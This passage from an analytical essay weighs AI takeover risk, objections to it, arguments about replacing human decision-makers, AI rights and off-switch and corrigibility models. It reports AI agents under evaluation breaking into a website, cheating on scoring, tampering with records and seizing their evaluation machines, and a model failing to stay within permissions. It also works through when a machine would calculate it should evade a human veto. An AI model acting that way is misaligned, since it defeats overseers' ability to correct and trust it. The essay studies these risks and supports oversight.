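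Even so, a disaster isn't necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people live in many places and circumstances, and societies have some capacity to recover. Anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why this wouldn't be enough for humanity to survive. Permanent loss of control needs less explaining, because it could happen while everyone stayed alive and even prosperous.

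### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing a large group of agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents broke into the site, cheated to get good marks and tampered with records. By the end they controlled the computers that were running their own evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. This is what one would expect from the premise about imperfect scores. Another incident that summer involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

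Christiano says that the Hugging Face attack and similar events have caused "very small-scale harms". But he also argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

These are large omissions. The blogger thezvi accepts most of Christiano's case, but *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) lists several ways a bigger version could still end well. The system might get its reward and have no further use for control, the risks of continuing might outweigh the gain, or people might notice in time. Yann LeCun is probably right that the agents escaped mainly because of engineering mistakes, but that doesn't explain why hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had asked for.

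In September OpenAI shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. This may be good news, since OpenAI found the fault in testing and gave up a launch because of it. But OpenAI had known about the Hugging Face attack since July, had strong reason to train this behaviour out of its next model, and hadn't managed to.

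### Putting a number on it

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to turn the argument into a probability. In a report that he summarised for students in *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, he split it into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The steps were that by 2070 it would be possible to build capable, planning agents (65%); that there would be strong incentives to do so (80%); that aligned agents would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that were still attractive to use (40%); that some of the misaligned agents would seek power in damaging ways (65%); that this would grow until humanity had lost all power (40%); and that the result would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six estimates gives about a 5% chance of such a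 catastrophe.

The calculation is useful mainly because readers can see where they disagree with it. Doubling the figure for the difficulty of alignment doubles the answer. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Christiano's numbers have drawn more attention, partly because of who he is. He was head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre until 2026, and in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026 and began them with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Journalists have quoted several of his figures without the conditions attached,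 and they measure different things:

| Date (2026) | What might happen | His estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | All things considered |
| 9 November | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build as fast and as easily as they can |
| 16 November | AI takeover within a year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | His overall view; significantly above 10% if developers go full speed without precautions |
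| 16 November | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | Development doesn't slow down |

The September figures come from a footnote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), and the two from 16 November come from an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The news site The Next Web gave the risk as "about 10%" in the headline of its article on the interview, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano's own wording was less precise, and so were his dates. On the first night of the lectures, he saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months. On the second, he said six to 18 months, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported. He told the audience that he had no quantitative model and that any number was somebody's subjective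 opinion.

His estimate for the next year seems to have more than doubled in about ten weeks, mostly because of the speed of AI progress. He said AI systems had made more progress in mathematics during October than people had made in the previous decade. On one set of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, AI systems did acceptable work on about 40%, up from less than 2% a year earlier. Three METR researchers had also spent weeks with private data at Anthropic and concluded that progress was speeding up, though they couldn't publish what they saw. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports all of this, and adds that he raised the odds of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

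None of that is evidence that the systems' aims had got worse. A reader who doubts that progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research can therefore discount the increase without disputing anything he says about alignment. Informed people differ on this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, a runaway acceleration will produce systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that the difference didn't matter much, because a serious plan is needed in either case.

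Infobae reports a remark by the news site Gizmodo that some safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Christiano runs such an organisation, but he puts its research programme's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, an estimate that would probably not help it raise money.

Even if his September figure were ten times too high, the chance of irreversibly losing control within a year would still be 1 in 250.

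### The reassuring evidence

Anthropic rates misalignment risk as "low" in the system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The company knows the model better than outsiders do, but it also sells it. Even if the rating is right, it applies to a model that people can still test and correct, while the argument about superintelligence concerns what would happen if people could no longer do so.

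Everyday experience supports the same conclusion. Kokotajlo and Erdil debated, in part, how much to infer from the fact that current systems mostly seem pretty nice. This should count as some evidence, because if training usually produced hostile aims, millions of users would probably have noticed by now. But a system that behaves well only while people can check would also seem nice under supervision, so this evidence can't rule out that possibility, which matters most.

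An August 2026 study bears more directly on the future. In it, AI systems doing the work of alignment researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. According to Wilbin, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, says that every major AI company intends to use AI to work out how to make very powerful AI safe. The study's result is a good start for that plan and evidence against the assumption that alignment must fall behind. But the systems may have reduced the failures without removing them, and known failures are easier to address than ones nobody has found yet.

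Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Reed (2026) that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a method's success on today's models may be poor evidence that it will work on later ones.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

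Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative to these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and people to have time to respond.

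They also dispute the premise about correction. To them, what matters is power, the ability to change the world, and people have always increased theirs with tools. They therefore say an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own. On misaligned aims, they argue that a firm would give a system important work only after it had proved reliable at less important work, so a system that took instructions disastrously literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of anything.

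This is a good answer to the crude version of the fear, in which a system told to make paperclips destroys the planet to make them. It is weaker against a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons, because such a system would also be reliable in small matters. The slow spread of technology also gives little protection against what happens inside the company that builds it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so no customer had to adopt them first. If people rely on AI to keep up with AI, they also need to be able to trust the AI that does the checking.

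In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" didn't mean trivial or predictable. Two months later they published a list of points of agreement with Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems. They also agreed that if somebody built and deployed a strong form of AGI soon, it would not be a normal technology.

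So the disagreement is largely about whether such a system is coming soon. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor has reason to think a ban unnecessary, but not that autonomous superintelligence would be safe. They also object to bans because restricting AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope when something went wrong.

### LeCun's doubts about language models

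LeCun believes language models will never reach human-level intelligence. In his view, learning to predict text doesn't give a system a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. If he is right, the leading companies are taking the wrong approach, and superintelligence is further away than they claim.

The recent results in mathematics make it riskier to rely on his view. They don't refute it, because a program can check a proof, while most problems in life can't be checked so clearly. But a system doesn't need to know how to fold laundry to break into a computer network, and his argument gives little reason to worry less about systems that are very good with symbols but bad at everything else.

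His second argument, made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and machines won't have it unless somebody builds it in. That may be true, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such an urge, just as a chess program doesn't need one to take its opponent's queen.

LeCun's own proposal may make this problem more likely. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine that plans its actions to satisfy objectives, some of which engineers would fix in advance. Such a machine would resemble the agents in Turner's theorem more than a language model does. It might be easier to control, because engineers would write its objectives down instead of hoping that training produced them. But people can easily write the wrong objectives, as the boat race shows.

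### Whether the fear diverts attention

Some critics care less about whether the argument is sound than about who benefits from it. James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, complains that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that their warnings make them look like humanity's reluctant guardians and help to justify enormous investment. Meanwhile, the public hears less about warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls, or about the Memphis neighbourhood that breathes the fumes from an AI company's site.

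O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, gave examples of policy efforts that focused on future AI systems rather than existing ones. In testimony to Congress, Sam Altman proposed a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today" and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. Companies then made voluntary commitments to the White House that applied only to models more powerful than any on the market. O'Shaughnessy advised leaders to ask whether fear of superintelligence was taking resources from known problems, justifying costly policies, or excluding civil-rights groups from policy discussions.

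Those are sensible things to ask of any bill. But a prediction can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. O'Shaughnessy wrote that evidence might one day emerge that superintelligence was more than science fiction, and three years later there is much more evidence than he had. The charge of self-interest also fits the present demand badly, because the Statement's signatories want to stop the companies from building the technology that supposedly justifies the companies' valuations.

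In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the fear crowds out other concerns among more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but stayed at least as worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. That is reassuring about the public, but it doesn't settle the matter for a parliament, which has limited time in each session. A legislature that enacted only the Statement's one sentence would not help O'Sullivan's warehouse worker. The Pro-Human Declaration is less open to this complaint because it also deals with present harms.

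A person can hold both worries. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence. He is more concerned that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI and leave the public weakened (Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*). He still supports a pause. He would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he doesn't trust the creators.

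## Weighing what is lost if the system works as intended

Some critics would refuse to let a superintelligent system make decisions in people's place even if it reliably did what its makers wanted. Their reasons matter to legislators because proof of control would not address them.

Parole is a useful test case. In an invented example, a state's parole board releases 1,000 prisoners a year, and 300 of them commit another crime within three years. An AI system would choose a different 1,000, of whom only 200 would reoffend. The state could use the system to assist the board, by giving members an estimate of each prisoner's risk and the grounds for it before they vote. Or it could replace the board with the system, whose verdict would determine whether a prisoner is released.

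The case for replacing the board is that each year it stays in charge, 100 more of the people it releases commit crimes, and 100 prisoners who would have stayed out of trouble remain in their cells. The philosopher James Moor made the general argument in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He imagined that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths, and that accident rates rose sharply whenever people overrode them. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral argument for not letting anyone override the computer.

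We already defer to those who decide better than we do, such as surgeons and autopilots, and human judgement is often poor. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated New York's judges following an algorithm's ranking of defendants awaiting trial. Misconduct by released defendants, mainly missed court dates, would have fallen by up to a quarter without jailing more people. Refusing a better decision usually harms someone other than the person who refuses it, so an argument against replacing human judgement has to be strong enough to justify that harm.

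### Judgement and calculation

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by rephrasing what the patient typed. He considered it a limited exercise in handling language, and was astounded when others hailed it as the beginning of automated psychotherapy (Angus, 1979, *Wisdom and Machines*). He responded with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

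Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some of these might be correct. But he wrote that they would always rest on grounds "no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry 2024, *Judging Computation*). According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his book, he distinguished deciding, a computation that someone can in principle program, from choosing, which comes from judgement and also draws on emotions and other things that nobody can put into numbers.

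Weizenbaum thought of computers as outsiders to human life, but Moor replied that a foreign doctor may treat a tribe's illnesses better than anyone in the tribe, and that a computer may be good at treating infections it can never catch. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by applying more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. When nobody can be certain which decision was correct, Moor would assess a computer by its justifications, much as one checks whether a professor grades fairly. He saw no reason in principle to reject a program's rulings if it justified them with excellent legal reasoning.

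Moor seems right that the grounds needn't always be unacceptable. Angus, who admired Weizenbaum's book, also complained that Weizenbaum explained what was wrong with calculation without saying what judgement consists of. One of Weizenbaum's own conclusions was that people shouldn't give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. That reason holds only until someone learns how, and a superintelligence might pass every test of wisdom anyone could devise.

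A narrower version of the argument still holds. The parole system may calculate that a prisoner has a one-in-five chance of committing another burglary, but no calculation from the facts alone can establish whether that risk justifies another year in prison. Moor took a similar view. He thought computers should never decide people's basic goals and priorities, but that this would hardly limit them, because people rarely change their goals. Parole cases suggest that he underestimated how often such decisions arise. One prisoner is dying, another has a small child, and a third has frightened his victim so badly that she has moved house. Somebody has to decide how much each of these facts should count, and a general commitment to safety and mercy won't settle it.

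None of this is a reason to keep the estimate from the board. There would be a reason if members came to discuss only what the estimate measures, and stopped discussing mercy because the report had no heading for it. Weizenbaum feared this. He believed that thinking in terms of computers had already led people to treat every problem as a technical one.

### Who answers for a bad decision

Even the better system releases 200 people a year who go on to commit crimes. If one of them kills somebody, the victim's family will want to know who is to blame. If a board made the decision, the family can at least name the people who voted for release.

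In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict what it will do. But a learning machine changes with experience, so neither can foresee how it will behave. Blaming them would therefore be unfair, and blaming the machine seems pointless. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

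In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to work out how people could avoid the gap. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. For example, the parole system should treat a prisoner differently if he becomes terminally ill, but not if he changes his name. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

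Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A state could abolish its parole board and still have meaningful human control, provided that someone, such as the minister who adopted the system, understood its errors and accepted the blame for them. The standard therefore allows more replacement of human decision-makers than its name suggests. But the tracing condition gets harder to meet as the system becomes more capable, and nobody may understand a superintelligence well enough to meet it.

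Much of the practical problem has a legal remedy. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) recommends strict duties of oversight, traceable code and financial security for potential harm. He opposes making the system itself legally responsible, an idea the European Parliament floated in 2017 as "electronic persons". If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Matthias has been more open to the idea, and his *From coder to creator* (2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines legally responsible. But he later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap in responsibility meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

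A law can make a company pay, but it can't produce a person who deserves the blame. Having someone to blame hardly seems enough on its own to justify 100 extra crimes a year, especially since human parole boards don't fully provide that either. American courts mostly don't let anyone sue board members over their decisions.

The gap can also arise when a system only assists. If a board member signs a recommendation she cannot assess, she takes the blame for a decision she didn't really make. So this argument depends less on who formally decides than on whether that person understands what she is deciding.

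### Being ruled by reasons nobody can follow

John Danaher, a law lecturer at the University of Galway, uses the word "algocracy" for government by algorithm. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argued that good results aren't enough to make public decisions legitimate, and that the people subject to those decisions should also be able to take part in the process and understand it. He worried that algorithms would produce results good enough to make people give up both.

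The argument resembles an older one against rule by experts. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone has a right to give orders because they know more. This makes the comparison with surgeons look weaker. A patient can refuse the operation or ask for a second opinion, and an airline passenger chose to board the plane, but a prisoner can't take his case to a different parole system.

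Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this to superintelligence and separates two problems that people often confuse. A system is opaque if people lack access to its reasoning. It is incomprehensible if they couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes. Judges could use it to inform a sentence but not to determine one, and they had to receive warnings about its limitations. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret, which a legislature could override. (It also wasn't much of a better judge. Later research found it no more accurate than untrained volunteers with a few facts about each case.)

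Disclosure wouldn't help against an incomprehensible system. A prisoner could receive its entire reasoning and still have nothing to argue with on appeal.

Defenders of an autonomous superintelligence could cite the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to follow its reasoning if they can check its record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but notes that people must still be able to assess the record independently. Parole shows how difficult that is even with ordinary systems. Nobody finds out what prisoners who were denied parole would have done, so the record shows wrongful releases but not wrongful refusals. A far more capable system might also change society so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it.

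Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks that people are unfree whenever somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. By that standard, a kindly superintelligence that nobody could overrule would still dominate the people it governed. This is a demanding idea of freedom, and a prisoner whom the system would release might reasonably care more about getting out than about being free in Pettit's sense.

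Rost also answers the charge that his test is rigged because ideas of legitimacy designed for human rulers are bound to exclude a superhuman one. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. That shows the test can be passed, but not that being able to understand a decision is worth more than getting a better one. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) sets a more modest standard. People have always lived under outside influences, so what matters is whether these come from an authority they recognise and whether they have meaningful ways to resist. A parole system might meet that standard if prisoners could appeal to a human court with the power to release them.

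If the board is free to reject a system's advice, the system doesn't rule anyone, so in principle this argument doesn't apply to systems that only assist. It would apply if members couldn't assess the advice and almost always followed it. The Wisconsin court's distinction between informing a sentence and determining it depends on the judge still being able to form her own view.

### Institutions that no longer need people

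The arguments so far concern individual decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when AI takes over so many decisions that institutions can manage without people. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but also, and possibly more, because they depend on human work.

About 60% of national income in the United States has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. By spending what they earn, workers give businesses a reason to produce what they want. Similarly, a government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers. The state could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and automated police wouldn't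 refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms and states would replace staff to keep up with their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits and distributing the money would move the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In their milder scenario people stay comfortable but lose influence, and in the extreme one they can't afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

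The writer Ruxandra Teslo calls the milder outcome the "Handover". According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), an engineer working on advanced models told her he expected human authority to disappear after superintelligence and preferred this to extinction. Teslo objects that people who had given up oversight couldn't know whether the system would stay benevolent, and that later generations would never get to choose. Sienicki and Sienicki consider such an outcome permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence, and they don't think dependence on AI necessarily leads to that loss.

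The best historical evidence comes from states that are funded mainly by oil revenue and need little from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. The paper weakens its case by wrongly claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are mostly fairly well off but have very little say in who governs them, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues predict. Norway has also earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found oil and still taxes its people heavily.

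In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks the scenario leaves out politics. He complains that all its feedback makes matters worse and that its society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people organise and resist, and they may start before the technology arrives. He is surely right that the process wouldn't be smooth. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, such as their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken that leverage and make protest easier to suppress. If they are right, it matters a great deal when people start resisting.

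Moor's objection has little force here, because somebody could agree that each replacement was an improvement and still object to their combined effect. This focus on combined effect also makes the argument a poor defence of any particular parole board, since automating one board would hardly end a state's dependence on its citizens.

This argument is also the easiest to extend to AI that assists people. Suppose one clerk with an AI assistant can do the work of ten. A person still makes every decision, but the employer no longer needs the other nine. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes another possibility, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the AI distorted the values expressed in the teams' work, the economy would drift away from what people want before any AI agent replaced them. The paper doesn't treat deference to AI as a problem in itself.

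### Whether to keep the parole board

A supporter of replacing the board would say that its dignity isn't worth 100 crimes a year, and that the prisoners it wrongly keeps inside have rights too. An opponent would say that the state owes everyone it locks up a reason they can dispute before somebody with the power to change the outcome.

They could both accept some arrangements. The legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and which considerations, such as illness, should count. The system could recommend whom to release, and a prisoner it turned down could have a hearing before people able to overrule it. Those people would sometimes be wrong. If their mistakes undid a tenth of the improvement, there would be ten more crimes a year, and many voters would probably accept that for the sake of a real hearing. Few would accept losing nine tenths of the improvement. People have a strong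 claim to contest decisions when the state uses force against them, but that claim has limits.

In an emergency department, replacing the triage nurse's judgement with a system that sorted patients better would be much easier to defend. The patient and the hospital want the same thing, a delay of minutes can kill, and hardly anyone would insist on debating the order of the queue. This no longer holds when two patients need the last ventilator, because the hospital then has to decide whose life takes priority.

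### Whether permanent control would wrong the machine

The losses discussed so far are all losses to people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that AI systems might one day have interests too. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), he and Mara Garza argued that two beings can deserve different moral treatment only if they differ in a relevant way. If an AI had the same capacities for thought and feeling as a person, being made of different material wouldn't count as a relevant difference. Its makers might even owe it more than they owe a stranger, as parents do their children.

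In a later essay, they argued that it would be wrong to design such a being as a contented servant, because it ought to have self-respect and be free to question the values its makers gave it. If a perfectly aligned superintelligence were a person in the moral sense, its willingness to obey might itself be evidence that it had been wronged.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also favour rights for AI, but mainly to protect humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) argues that a system people can switch off or exploit at will has good reason to attack first. Rights to make contracts, own property and bring legal claims would give it something to gain from peace. The argument applies to systems whose goals conflict with ours, whether or not those systems feel anything.

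One reply is that nobody knows whether any AI system has interests, and a chatbot's fluent complaint is poor evidence that it does. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should at present. He warns against what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", the temptation to credit a machine with moral agency because it behaves socially. Schwitzgebel recommends not building systems whose moral status is this unclear, because giving them full rights could lead us to sacrifice human lives for systems that feel nothing, while denying them rights could lead us to commit terrible wrongs against systems that do feel.

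Temporary control also differs from permanent control. A public health officer may quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong, provided she releases him once she knows he isn't infectious. People could similarly justify controlling a new kind of mind while they studied it, but only if they had a procedure for ending the control.

Granting AI systems property rights could speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since the systems could accumulate their own wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through special corporations with human owners. It responds to the concern about wealth by arguing that the returns from automated labour will go somewhere in any case, and that owners wouldn't readily let a corporation's assets serve an AI's private goals. The claim about owners is plausible when they understand what the business is doing,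 but less so when a superintelligence runs it.

Schwitzgebel's objection is therefore a bigger problem for people who would build superintelligence and keep it under permanent control than for those who would prohibit it, because nobody can wrong a system that doesn't exist.

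## Working out when a human veto is worth having

A human veto over a machine prevents harm when the machine is wrong and the person is right, and does harm when the reverse is true. Whether to insist on a veto therefore depends on how often each of them errs and how serious the errors are. A small mathematical model helps to work this out.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot considering an action on a person's behalf. Its designers have programmed it to do whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly what she wants. Call the action's value to her *U*, which may be positive or negative. The robot has three choices:

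1. It can act at once, bypassing her, and she gets *U*.
2. It can stand down by switching itself off, and she gets 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. If she lets it go ahead she gets *U*, and if she switches it off she gets 0.

Suppose she judges perfectly. She allows the action when *U* is above zero and stops it otherwise, so on average she gets E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks *U* might be. A robot that doesn't ask must choose between acting and standing down without knowing *U*, so the best it can achieve on average is max(E[*U*], 0). Asking is never worth less than that, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. Asking is worth strictly more if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

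Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, illustrates this with a hotel booking, an example that Neth (2025) works through in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A digital assistant estimates that an expensive hotel could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. Asking the user first is worth 18 on average, because she will turn down the hotel in the 40% of cases where she would regret it.

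The model shows how a robot that can disable its off switch could still have a reason to leave it alone. If the human presses the switch, that is evidence that the robot's action was bad for her. A power cut would also stop the robot, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether the action was bad.

### A judge who makes mistakes

In an invented example, an AI system proposes an action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking has an expected value of 9 − 10 = −1, so standing down, which is worth 0, would be better. If a human who always judges correctly can veto the action, the proposal has an expected value of 9.

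Suppose the judge errs at a rate *e* in either direction. She approves a good action with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 9(1 − *e*), and approves a bad one with probability *e*, which subtracts 10*e*. Deferring to her is therefore worth 9 − 19*e*, which beats standing down as long as she errs less than about 47% of the time, a threshold only slightly better than a coin flip.

If the chance of the bad outcome is only 0.01, acting without asking is worth 8.9 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.9*e*. The veto is then worth having only if she errs less than about 9% of the time. A judge who is wrong one time in five would therefore make the expected result worse with the reliable system, though she would help a great deal with the risky one.

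Often nobody knows which kind of system they have. Giving each even odds means averaging the two sets of figures:

| System | Act without asking | Stand down | Ask a judge with error rate *e* | Asking is best while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky (10% chance of disaster) | −1 | 0 | 9 − 19*e* | 47% |
| Reliable (1% chance of disaster) | 8.9 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.9*e* | 9% |
| Unknown, with even odds | 3.95 | 0 | 9.45 − 14.95*e* | 37% |

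Opponents of mandatory oversight can point to the 9%, because a reviewer can go from useful to harmful as systems improve, even if she does her job as well as before. Supporters can point to the 37%, because a system has to be reliable and somebody also has to know that it is.

In this example, they could find out fairly quickly whether the system is the reliable one. After 50 actions in a row without a disaster, the chance that it is rises from 50% to more than 99%. But this assumes that the system's behaviour under observation is representative of its later behaviour, which people who fear misaligned systems dispute.

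A regulator should also be wary of a single accuracy figure for the judge. A judge who approved everything the risky system proposed would be right 90% of the time, yet the result would be −1, the same as having no judge. The result depends on how often she stops bad actions and how often she blocks good ones, so the regulator needs to measure the two rates separately.

### What obedience costs

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues gave an example in which a veto would be foolish. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show her a big red off switch.

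In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows a person's every order literally with one that uses many orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. They proved that the best possible robot of the second kind does at least as well as the obedient one, and does better if the person ever makes a mistake. In their simulations, the estimating robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

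This assumes that the robot has a sound model of what people care about. When the researchers left some of what mattered to the person out of the model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and it sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether they make sense under its model. If too many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying.

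Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience". This supports a veto that a legislature could relax as evidence accumulates, but gives little support for removing the veto just because a developer is confident in its product.

### Machines with no reason to defer

The off-switch result depends on the machine being unsure of the action's value. If the machine is certain, the person's answer can't teach it anything, so waiting for a perfect judge is no better than doing what it already thinks best, and waiting for a fallible one is worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about fallible judges in a different version of the model.

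An assistant can do better by not asking even when it isn't certain what its user wants. Neth considers an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like the hotel, with the hotel's possible value to her spread evenly from −10 to +90. The expected value is 40 if the assistant books without asking and 40.5 if it asks first and her answer is reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or she is deceiving herself, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

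Neth also separates deferring from learning. Under the model's standard assumptions, the assistant can lose by being bound by the human's answer, but never by hearing it, because it can still ignore what it hears. A law that only required a system to consult a person would therefore not address whether the person's answer should be binding.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless. If its initial assumptions about people are strange, it may refuse to defer to them for reasons that look absurd to everyone else. Neth thinks those assumptions are probably as hard to specify correctly as the goal itself.

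A machine convinced that it is the reliable system in the table would apply the 9% threshold, while the public, which can't tell whether it is, should apply the 37% threshold. If the judge errs 20% of the time, the machine has a reason to evade a veto that the public should want. The public therefore needs a machine that accepts the veto even when it calculates that the veto isn't worth having.

Nate Soares and three colleagues described this property in *Corrigibility* (2015). *New paper* (2014), an announcement of their work by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such a system would let its programmers change it or turn it off and would not deceive them. It would also repair its off switch if it broke and keep itself correctable as it developed.

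An obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the reward is too small, the machine has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, a reason to get them to press it. A reward that exactly balances these incentives makes the machine indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but then it has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and his colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open".

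### Fully updated deference

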